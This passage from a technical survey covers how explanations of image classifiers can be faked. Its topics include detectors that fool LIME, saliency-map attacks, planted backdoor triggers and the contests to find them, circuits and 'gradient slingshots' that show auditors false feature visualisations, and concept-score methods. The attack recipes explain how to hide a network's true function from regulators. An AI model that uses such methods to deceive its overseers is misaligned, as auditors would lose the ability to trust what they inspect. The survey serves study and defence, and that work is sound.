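Slack and colleagues ran all their experiments on tabular data rather than images. One dataset, COMPAS, describes 6,172 defendants in a Florida county. Its biased rule predicted "high risk" for every African-American defendant and for nobody else, while the innocent rule used one or two made-up features unrelated to race. Of the other two datasets, one covered crime in 1,994 communities and the other covered 1,000 credit applicants in Germany. Slack and colleagues report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race or gender as important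 for any test case, although the biased rules used nothing else.

The same trick could plausibly work on photographs. LIME greys out superpixels, and real photographs rarely contain flat grey patches of that shape, so a detector might recognise LIME's altered copies more easily than it did with tables. A classifier could then label an animal a wolf because of the snow in real photographs, but use the shape of the ears when grey patches were detected. Filling the hidden superpixels with realistic content would make the copies harder to recognise. *SHLIME* (2025) considers the same scenario, in which a regulator can only query the model, and aims to foil the attack.

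### Changing the class while the map stays plausible

The attacks so far leave the prediction alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, combined them with an ordinary adversarial attack, so that the network gives the wrong class and the map still looks right. For a target class $c_t$ and a target map $m_t$, usually the map of the unaltered picture, their attack minimises

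$$-\log f_{c_t}(x) + \lambda\,\|g(x) - m_t\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f_{c_t}$ is the probability of the target class, $g$ produces the map and $x_0$ is the original picture.

An attack can change the prediction while leaving the displayed saliency map the same. Class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM, splits a class score into contributions from the cells of a small grid, often 7 by 7. The score determines the sum of these contributions but not how they are distributed across the grid. Suppose the grid has only four cells, and the gull photograph has the values 4, 1, 0 and 0 for "gull" and 1, 1, 1 and 1 for "albatross". The scores are 5 and 4, so the network predicts "gull". If an attack changes the "albatross" values to 4.8, 1.2, 0 and 0, that score rises to 6 and the prediction becomes "albatross". Once rescaled for display,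 the new "albatross" map is identical to the old "gull" map.

Zhang and colleagues attacked four kinds of saliency method. The attack needed no changes for CAM, but for the plain gradient they smoothed the ReLU units. RTS trains a separate network to draw the maps, so the attack also had to manipulate that network's internal features. MASK searches for a new mask for every picture, so they alternated between updating the picture and updating the mask. They tested the attacks on standard benchmarks and skin cancer diagnosis, and report that an attacker could choose the class and the map freely. All the attacks assume full access to the classifier and the saliency method.

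Zhang and colleagues blame a gap between prediction and explanation. The map accounts for only part of what the classifier does, and the attacker uses the rest. The gap is easiest to see in RTS, where the network that draws the maps doesn't use the classifier at all after training. Attacks designed for one kind of method often failed against another, so they suggest explaining each prediction with several methods. This would stop an attacker who didn't know about the defense, but one who did could add a term to the loss for each method. They also propose adversarial interpretation distillation, which trains the saliency method on attacked pictures, much as adversarial training does for a classifier.

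### Certified maps

Randomised smoothing can certify a saliency map as well as a class. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, guarantee that at least $i$ of the $K$ most salient pixels stay among the top $K$, whatever an attacker does within a Euclidean distance $\rho$. Let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest value in a map that averages over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, with all values between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds if

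$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]}.$$

For example, let $K = 100$, $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, and suppose the 80th largest value is 0.9 and the 120th is 0.4. The left side is $\Phi(1.28 - 0.6) \approx 0.75$, which is more than 0.4, so at least 80 of the top 100 pixels must remain. If fewer remained, at least 21 other pixels would have entered the top 100. At least one of them would have come from rank 121 or lower and overtaken one of the original top 80, which the inequality rules out.

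Ordinary SmoothGrad gives no useful guarantee, because with the usual 50 noisy copies, the uncertainty in the averages alone requires a gap of 0.79 between the two values. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies and also changed the map. In each noisy copy, they assigned 1 to the pixels with the largest gradients (for example, the top 10%) and 0 to the rest, so a pixel's final value is the share of copies in which it received a 1. This version, Sparsified SmoothGrad, gives guarantees on ImageNet.

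The guarantees cover only very small changes. In the published ImageNet bounds for different sparsity settings, $\rho$ is 0.03. An attacker who moves every colour value by 8/255 makes a change of length 12.2, about 400 times as long. In an ordinary image file, a change of length 0.03 can alter at most 58 of the 150,528 colour values, each by a single step of 1/255. The certificate also covers only stability, so a map that always highlighted the centre of the picture would get a perfect one.

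Other defences act during training. Ross and Doshi-Velez showed in 2018 that penalising large gradients makes a network more robust and its maps easier to read. In 2024, Gong, Dou and Farnia replaced the fixed budget of adversarial training with a penalty that gives the gradients a desired structure. Whether such training protects the maps from attack is less clear. Levine and colleagues observed that standard adversarial training did not make the maps robust. Working mainly from an analysis of linear classifiers, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training makes maps sparser and more stable when the input changes, but can make them less stable relative to changes in the model's output.

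The corner example suggests why protecting the prediction might not protect the saliency map. Multiplying the example's score by 0.01 makes the gradient a hundred times smaller, but the map still jumps from beak to wing because, after rescaling, the map depends only on the gradient's direction. Training that shrinks gradients doesn't necessarily stop their direction from changing.

### Why adversarial training gives clearer maps

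Robust networks do have maps that look better. In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues noticed that after adversarial training the outlines of the object appear in a network's gradient maps. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a linear classifier that answers according to the sign of $x \cdot z$, where $z$ is its list of weights and also its saliency map. The distance from a picture $x$ to the decision boundary is

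$$\rho(x) = \frac{|x \cdot z|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the picture and the map. Take a picture of two pixels with values 3 and 4. With weights (4, −3) the distance is 0, with (1, 0) it is 3, and with (3, 4) it is 5, the largest possible. The classifier is thus most robust on this picture when its map is a copy of the picture.

For neural networks, which aren't linear, Etmann and colleagues prove only an upper bound on an estimate of robustness, with error terms that can be large. They also trained networks of varying robustness by penalising large gradients of the loss. The typical alignment between an image and its saliency map rose with typical robustness on ImageNet, while on handwritten digits it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and robustness were less closely related than the linear theory predicts.

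This explanation should make us a little suspicious of clear maps. Adebayo and colleagues had warned that a map can look convincing because it resembles the photograph, and alignment measures that resemblance. Etmann and colleagues caution against equating alignment with interpretability. In a black area of a digit image, for instance, the map could show that the absence of a stroke mattered, but the product $x \cdot z$ would ignore it.

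A later theory accounts for a different property, the small number of pixels that such maps highlight. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, start from the damage an attacker can do. For small changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per value, the score can move by about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta = \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

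Training against this attacker therefore penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values (its $\ell_1$ norm), which favours gradients concentrated on few pixels. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same Euclidean length, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and 1.4, so the first incurs a smaller penalty.

Lunk and colleagues' theorem makes this precise for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient plus a measure of the function's complexity. The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual kind only for certain losses, and they don't claim to prove it for deep networks.

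They checked the prediction on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Even a small attack budget, which barely affected accuracy, reduced the $\ell_1$ norm and increased the share of gradient values below a threshold. Shrinking the whole gradient would also increase that share, but Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on overall scale, showed the same trend, so the gradients did become more concentrated. Training against attackers with a Euclidean limit did not increase Hoyer sparsity, as the theory predicts, since a Euclidean penalty is the same for the sparse vector (1, 0) as for (0.6, 0.8).

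### Skin lesions

Clear maps would be especially useful in medicine. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on 2,400 photographs of three kinds of skin lesion, including melanoma. After adversarial training, the gradient maps were sharper and lay mostly inside the lesion. On a melanoma, the integrated gradients map followed the changes in colour that doctors look for. The attacks in training had a Euclidean limit, so the new theory of sparsity doesn't explain these maps, and the alignment of picture and map is a better explanation.

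Some maps still marked hairs or dark regions of the photograph, and others were mostly noise. The result also depended heavily on the strength of the attacks used in training, and the best strength seemed to vary from picture to picture. The researchers had no reference map for each lesion, so they judged the maps by eye and counted a map as coherent if it highlighted the lesion rather than the background. If a network used the hairs, an accurate map would score badly by this standard. Covering the hairs and running the network again would show whether it used them.

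Margeloiu and colleagues also found that further training an already robust network in the ordinary way, at a low learning rate, made its maps even sharper. Since ordinary training does nothing to preserve robustness, a sharp map is poor evidence that a network is hard to fool. They warn that doctors who see such maps may become overconfident, and they consider the method unready for clinical use.

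### Whether the map or the network is at fault

Researchers disagree about what has failed when a tiny change to an image alters its saliency map. Ghorbani and colleagues defend the saliency methods. A gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact point, both before and after the attack, so in their view the network is fragile and the maps reflect this accurately. Dombrowski and colleagues also find the cause in the network's geometry, but they fix the explanation and leave the network unchanged. Heo and colleagues consider it a flaw in a saliency method if it is easily fooled, and propose that every method should have to withstand their manipulation as well as pass the randomisation tests.

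The first view is right about what a gradient is, but the doctor doing the biopsy needs to know which part of the tissue led to the diagnosis, not the effect of infinitely small changes to pixels. In the corner example, each gradient is correct at its own point, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the network needs the beak and ignores the wing, because removing either one changes the score by at most 0.01, both before and after the attack.

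Covering parts of the picture can therefore help show whether an attack changed the evidence the network uses or only the map. If covering the same region has the same effect on the network's output for the original and attacked pictures but the maps differ, the network still uses the same evidence and the map is misleading. If the effect also differs, the attack has changed what the network relies on, and a faithful map should change too. Heo and colleagues made this comparison for manipulated weights and found that the maps were misleading. In the two studies that attacked pictures, the main results compare maps only with other maps, so they show that the maps changed but not how often the evidence changed too.

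## Activation visualisation and how its pictures can be faked

A saliency map explains one prediction, so it can expose a shortcut only if someone already has a picture that contains it. Activation visualisation explains a unit of the network, and its synthesised images may reveal a weakness that no test photograph shows. This makes the method attractive for auditing, but whoever controls the network can also control the images an auditor sees.

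### Climbing the gradient of one unit

The unit can be a neuron, a channel (one filter applied all over the picture) or the score of a class. It can also be a direction $v$ in the activations of a layer. If $g(x)$ is the list of these activations for image $x$, the unit's activation is $f(x) = v \cdot g(x)$, and activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

The simplest way is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and keep the few with the highest activation, called the top-activating images. The alternative is to synthesise an image. This search starts from random noise and repeats

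$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon\,\nabla_x f(r(x)),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $r$ is a regulariser, which keeps the picture readable. Without $r$, the procedure resembles PGD with no limit on the size of the change. It tends to produce fine speckle that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a viewer. A common regulariser shifts, scales or rotates the image at random before every step, so only patterns that survive these changes build up. Many versions also adjust the coarse and fine waves that make up the image (its Fourier components) instead of separate pixels.

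Erhan and colleagues proposed the method in 2009. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added regularisers that made the pictures more recognisable. The version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described in *Feature Visualization* (2017) became standard.

If the photographs that most activate a unit all show gulls over water, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the gulls or the water. A synthesised picture could show water alone, but its appearance also depends on the regulariser, and people often struggle to interpret it. Borowski and colleagues reported in 2020 that well-chosen photographs explain a network's activations better than synthesised pictures do.

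### Patches suggested by an activation atlas

Networks rarely use one unit in isolation, so *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) visualised common combinations of units. The researchers ran a million ImageNet training photographs through a network called InceptionV1 and kept the list of activations at one random position in each. They used a standard algorithm to arrange the lists on a plane, with similar ones close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and synthesised a picture for each average.

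To match an average $v$, they maximised

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^n} = \|h\|\,\|v\|\cos^{n+1}\theta,$$

where $h$ is the picture's list of activations at one position and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$. The power of the cosine penalises a picture that activates the layer strongly in the wrong direction. With $n=1$, for example, an angle of 60 degrees reduces the value to a quarter instead of a half.

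They also estimated how much each activation supports each class, using the product $h \cdot \nabla_h S_c$, where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. Plotting the difference in support between two classes showed what the network uses to tell them apart. One picture that supported "great white shark" over "grey whale" also supported "baseball". One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

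This suggested an attack that a person could do by hand. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the prediction to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The network also seemed to recognise scuba divers' air tanks with a detector for steam locomotives. Carter and colleagues tried ten patches for each of their class pairs on 1,000 training photographs. The patches produced the intended class in about two-fifths of the images, and in about half with the best size and corner. They compared each patch with one of random noise to check that the patches didn't work merely by covering the animal.

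Patches optimised by computer work far more reliably than those found with the atlas, and not every pair of classes yielded a usable patch. Still, the atlas helped people find a weakness they had not thought to look for, and pasting in the baseball confirmed that weakness independently of the atlas.

### Finding planted triggers

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how many a visualisation misses. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting the weaknesses themselves. They trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes through ImageNet, with a few pictures altered or relabelled, so that each of 12 triggers, four from each of three types, would produce a chosen wrong class. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

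| Type of trigger | Example | Success rates of the four triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92.0 to 98.0 |
| Style of the whole picture | Elephant-skin texture gives "ice cream" | 82.0 to 100 |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 30.8 to 42.8 |

The researchers then tested nine tools that synthesise or assemble features. Each tool produced 100 pictures for each trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on that tool's objective. Participants saw these ten and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each tool was judged by a different group of 100 people, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine tools.

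The best single tool helped people find the triggers only 49% of the time. The better tools included two that use an image generator to draw patches that fool the network, and SNAFUE, which searches for natural images that resemble such patches. Activation maximisation of the target class did about as well when a small network drew the picture, but had little success when it adjusted Fourier components, so its success depended on how the image was constructed. TABOR, a tool designed to recover triggers, was also among the worst.

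Visualising ten inner neurons that contributed to the target class worked less well than visualising the class score. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern of several neurons, and that many of the selected neurons respond to something irrelevant. No tool was generally successful with the style triggers. People did best overall when shown the pictures from all nine tools, though the lead was not statistically significant.

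Saliency maps had an easier task, because the researchers applied them to images that already contained the trigger, but most of the 16 methods still struggled to mark the patch better than an edge detector did. The tests of the visualisation tools also started from the class that the trigger produced and supplied a list of eight possible answers. An auditor of an unknown network might have to search all 1,000 classes without such a list.

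A public competition later set the same task and added four triggers for entrants to guess by any method. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the guesses. The column headings give each trigger, with the class it produced in brackets.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
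| SNAFUE | Found | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Found | Found | Found | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Found | Basket | Found | Found |
| TextCAVs | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Found | Found | Found | Found |

Some of the wrong guesses reveal a general difficulty, because the pictures behind them probably showed ordinary evidence for the class instead of the planted trigger. A barrel looks like a drum, for example, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. The entrants behind Prototype Generation, a form of activation maximisation, noticed that maximising the class score tended to hide triggers behind stronger natural features.

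The two entries that found all four triggers avoided this by comparing the altered network with a clean one. Instead of producing pictures, TextCAVs lists words to which the altered network is more sensitive than the clean one. RFLA-Gen2 trains an image generator to draw patches that fool the altered network, and also uses differences between the two networks' predictions. It beat the 49% record in the survey part of the competition, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks it first, ahead of FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. An auditor often has no clean copy, and the style triggers remained hard to find even in the competition.

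### A circuit that recognises visualisation

The planted triggers were not designed to evade these tools. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) considered a company that wants to hide a unit's function from a regulator who uses activation visualisation. They added a small circuit that responds differently to photographs and synthesised pictures, much as the classifier of Slack and colleagues behaves differently when tested with LIME.

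Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. A small classifier $E$ outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture at any stage of synthesis. Two intermediate units block one signal or the other, using a large constant $k$, and the new unit $A$ adds up their outputs:

$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad A = B + C.$$

With $k = 100$ and invented activations, the circuit works as follows.

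| Input | $F$ | $D$ | $E$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Finished visualisation | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

On photographs, $A$ detects feathers. When the auditor starts from noise, only the doughnut signal gets through, so the gradient leads to a picture of a doughnut. The classifier can easily distinguish photographs from noise and synthesised pictures because they look so different, and it was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 such a circuit, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit display an arbitrary image, such as the Mona Lisa.

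Their second method needs no classifier and instead relies on synthesised pictures usually activating a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. They added filters to a ResNet-50 with a threshold so high that photographs never activated them. During visualisation the activation passed the threshold, and the added filters determined the picture. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

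Both methods require control over the network's structure, so an auditor who can inspect the architecture may notice the extra parts.

### Whether photographs take the same path

The circuit works by sending photographs and synthesised pictures along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues wondered whether this also happens in a network that nobody has altered. They synthesised pictures for the classes of an ordinary InceptionV1 and recorded the activations in each layer. They then computed the rank correlation between these and the activations for photographs of the same class. To make layers comparable, they rescaled the result:

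$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ compares the picture with photographs of its class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ compares two photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ compares photographs of different classes. If these correlations were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, for instance, $s$ would be 0.1.

The similarity score was close to zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthesised cat and a photograph of a pizza produced activations that were about equally different from those of a photographed cat.

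Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. They acknowledge that differences between its processing of synthesised pictures and photographs are harmless in early layers, since a synthesised picture may have odd colours or textures. The differences continue in middle layers, which is more worrying because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects. The pictures correctly show one way to activate a unit, but photographs may activate it in another way. The main experiment covers one network and one method of making the pictures.

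### What a maximum can establish

A better recipe would not remove the basic limitation, because the image with the highest activation says little about the activation of other images. Suppose a unit's activation depends on a beak $x_1$ and a wing $x_2$, each between 0 (absent) and 1 (clearly visible):

$$f(x) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2, \qquad 0 < a < 1.$$

For any value of $a$, the unit's activation has a maximum of 1, when both parts are visible, and a minimum of 0, when neither is. Units with $a = 0.9$ and $a = 0.1$ therefore have identical visualisations, even though a photograph with a beak and no wing gives an activation of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

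Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a viewer has the images that give a unit's exact minimum and maximum, along with both values, and uses any rule at all to predict its activation on other images. For every unit $f$ there is another unit $f'$ with the same minimum and maximum for which the viewer's prediction $\hat f$ has an error of at least

$$\max_x |f'(x) - \hat f(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

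Always guessing the midpoint would never do worse than this, so in the worst case the pictures are no help. The theorem applies to neural networks in general, including those trained to minimise their error on a dataset. A second theorem shows that the pictures can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require strong extra knowledge about the function, such as that it is linear in a single input or, for the easier question, that it changes slowly enough.

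These theorems are about guarantees, so they don't establish how often visualisations mislead in practice. The trigger studies show that visualisations can be informative. The paper recommends using them to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs from the dataset as well.

### Gradient slingshots

An attacker can also fake the picture without adding parts to the network. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the existing weights so that the search leads from its usual starting point to a picture they chose. The unit can keep its normal response to photographs because they lie elsewhere in the space of images.

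If $q$ is the current picture, written in whatever form the search adjusts, and $q^t$ is the target, the attacker trains the unit's gradient to be

$$\nabla f(q) = \gamma\,(q^t - q)$$

throughout a "tunnel" that connects the likely starting points to the target. Here $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Each step of plain gradient ascent then multiplies the distance to the target by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma = 0.1$, about half a percent of the original distance remains after 50 steps. The proof covers only ascent without a regulariser, though the experiments also fooled regularised versions.

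The training loss has two terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{preserve}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{manipulate}}.$$

The first keeps the layer's activations on real images unchanged, and the second enforces the gradient in the tunnel. The attacker needs access to the weights and a sample of images, and must know the noise the auditor will start from. For large datasets, between 0.1% and 10% of the images were enough.

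In one test, the goal was to make the visualisation of a ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit show a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The table shows how closely the visualisation matched this target, measured by the similarity of their CLIP vectors.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.13 | 0.69 |
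| 0.50 | 71.52 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 21.97 | 0.60 |

When the attack lowered accuracy by one percentage point, the picture took on the Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole scene. On small images, the copies were nearly perfect. The attack also reduced accuracy less in larger networks. Among 16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the four narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, and the four widest lost between 2 and 5.

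Because the attack depends on the starting noise, an auditor might avoid the tunnel by starting from an unusual image, such as a photograph. The attacker could respond by widening the tunnel, but this would probably reduce accuracy more.

### Sparse autoencoder features and a hidden rifle

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers increasingly visualise directions instead. One way to find such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations $g(x)$ as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions $d_k$:

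$$g(x) \approx \sum_k s_k(x)\,d_k, \qquad \text{with most } s_k(x) = 0.$$

Each direction is a candidate feature, and a picture that strongly activates it may show what it represents. Bareeva and colleagues describe an auditor who finds features this way, interprets them using only synthesised pictures, and then calculates how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

One example is a weapon detector built on CLIP and deliberately trained to label assault rifles as harmless. In the original model, the visualisation of the rifle feature clearly shows a rifle. An auditor who saw that this feature counted towards "not a weapon" would discover the fault. After the attack, the visualisation shows a penguin, although the feature still separates rifles from other images perfectly and the detector still classifies every rifle as harmless. The detector's accuracy on other weapons fell only from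 99.3% to 98.0%.

The experiment shows that an attacker can fake the visualisation of a direction as well as a single neuron. But the researchers obtained the rifle direction by comparing average activations, not by training a sparse autoencoder. An auditor's autoencoder might find a slightly different direction or split the rifle concept across several features, and a second training run might split it differently. This instability would make the features harder to interpret, but it might also make them harder to attack, because the attacker would have to fake the pictures of directions the auditor had not yet chosen.

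### Replacing the top-activating images

As a defence against the slingshot, Bareeva and colleagues propose also looking at the photographs that most activate a unit. This should expose the attack, because its training preserves the unit's response to photographs. Of the 100 images that most activated the rifle feature, about 91 were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, although the top image was now a Dalmatian. An auditor who saw a synthesised penguin beside photographs of rifles would know that something was wrong, but this requires a collection that contains rifles.

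Attackers can manipulate the photographs too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned AlexNet, an older image classifier, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Their push-down attack lowers a channel's response to its ten top-activating images, so that others take their place. The push-up attack promotes decoys, here 100 photographs of goldfish, by minimising

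$$\sum_{x^*}\sum_{x} \max\big(0,\ \|f_j(x)\|^2 - \|f_j(x^*)\|^2\big),$$

where $f_j$ is the channel's map of activations, $x^*$ runs over the decoys and $x$ over the training images. The sum is zero only when every decoy activates the channel at least as strongly as every training image.

Attacking all the channels in the last convolutional layer reduced the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Push-down replaced nearly all the top images in the published examples, and push-up replaced some or all of the top ten images with goldfish in many channels. Early layers, which detect edges and colours, were harder to manipulate.

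A third attack hides bias. Nanfack and colleagues chose 200 units related to people and used gender labels to give each unit similar average activations for men and women. One unit's top 30 images became almost twice as balanced, but the network stayed nearly as unfair as before. For "baseball player", the gap between the percentages of male and female players it correctly recognised fell only from about 77 to 73 percentage points.

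It is unclear whether the push-down attack misrepresents a channel. If the channel no longer responds to its old images, the new ones correctly show what it now does, and the old function may have moved elsewhere in the network. The researchers checked for this and found little sign of it. The push-up attack is more misleading because goldfish took the top places even though the channel still ranked most images in a similar order to before.

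Synthesised pictures barely changed under these attacks. In one case the picture still suggested a cat, while most of the top photographs showed goldfish. Comparing the two kinds of picture can therefore expose either attack on its own. An attacker who expected the comparison could try to fake both at once, though neither group tested this. A safer check is to change real photographs, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball. If a feature supposedly detects penguins, adding a penguin to a photograph should activate it and adding a rifle should not.

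## Concept scores and prototypes misled through their reference images

A unit's top-activating photographs can only come from the collection an auditor searches. Concept scores and prototypes depend even more on a set of images. A concept score measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class, using example images to define the concept. Prototypes explain a prediction by the photograph's similarity to stored image patches. Whoever controls these reference images can change the explanation without altering the photograph that the network classifies.

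### How TCAV scores a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which works on an ordinary network trained without concept labels. The user collects images that show the concept (30 were enough in one case) and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer of the network. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images.

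Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, and let $h_k$ compute the score of class $k$ from them. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the slope of the score in the direction $v$, and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which this slope is positive:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

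In an invented example, a layer has two units. The striped images have average activations of 5 and 4, the random images have averages of 1 and 1, and both groups are equally spread out in every direction. The vector then points from the random average to the striped average, so $v = (4, 3)/5 = (0.8, 0.6)$.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" score | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
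| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (3, −2) | 1.2 |

More stripes would raise the "zebra" score in three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Any set of images yields a vector, but the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times with new random images, and reject a concept if its average score does not differ significantly from 0.5. On one network, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. The scores that passed the test linked red to fire engines and the concept "female" to aprons.

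Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could measure. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, each with a different share of wrong captions. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how far a network relied on the object, and the TCAV scores closely followed that accuracy. Fifty people who saw saliency maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the object or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

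A concept vector represents whatever its example images have in common, which may not match the concept's name. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the example images wore suits.

### Concepts cut out of photographs

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds concepts automatically. ACE divides each of 50 photographs of a class three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, and passes each of these segments through the network as a separate image. It groups the segments into 25 clusters by their activations, keeps the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre and discards clusters that come from only a few photographs. The segments in each remaining cluster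 serve as the example images for a TCAV score.

For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training pictures they checked. They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes they tried, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. This result agrees with other evidence that networks rely on texture, and it supports the concept scores independently of TCAV.

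However, a cut-out segment is an odd image, like LIME's greyed-out copies. ACE enlarges the segment to the network's input size and fills the empty space with grey. A small wheel may therefore look huge and distorted, and the network's activations may reflect the grey and the outline as much as the wheel.

HU-MCD, described by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), avoids most of the padding and rescaling. It outlines regions with SAM and leaves each one at its original size and position. The network receives the photograph and a mask of the region. In every layer after the first, it discards activations that depend only on hidden pixels and fills the region's border with averages of neighbouring values. The first layer still receives a narrow band around the region, because otherwise the padding could erase the shape of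 a precisely outlined object, such as a wheel.

HU-MCD also represents a concept by several directions instead of one, and divides the network's final list of features $\phi$ into a part $\phi_j$ for each concept and a remainder. If $w$ is the list of weights for a class, its score is (apart from a constant)

$$w\cdot\phi = \sum_j w\cdot\phi_j + w\cdot\phi_{\text{rest}}.$$

The last term shows how much of the score the discovered concepts leave unexplained, which ACE doesn't measure.

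In one study, 41 participants saw highlighted regions and chose which of five concepts from the same class each region belonged to. They chose correctly 70.2% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD, which HU-MCD builds on, while guessing would give 20%. In an earlier study by Ghorbani and colleagues, participants found the odd one out among six segments 99% of the time with ACE's concepts, but telling apart concepts of a single class is harder. HU-MCD also did better than ACE in deletion and insertion tests on ten ImageNet classes. The experiments don't cover attacks, and more natural cut-outs would not stop someone from tampering with the source photographs.

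### Making corgis important for honeycombs

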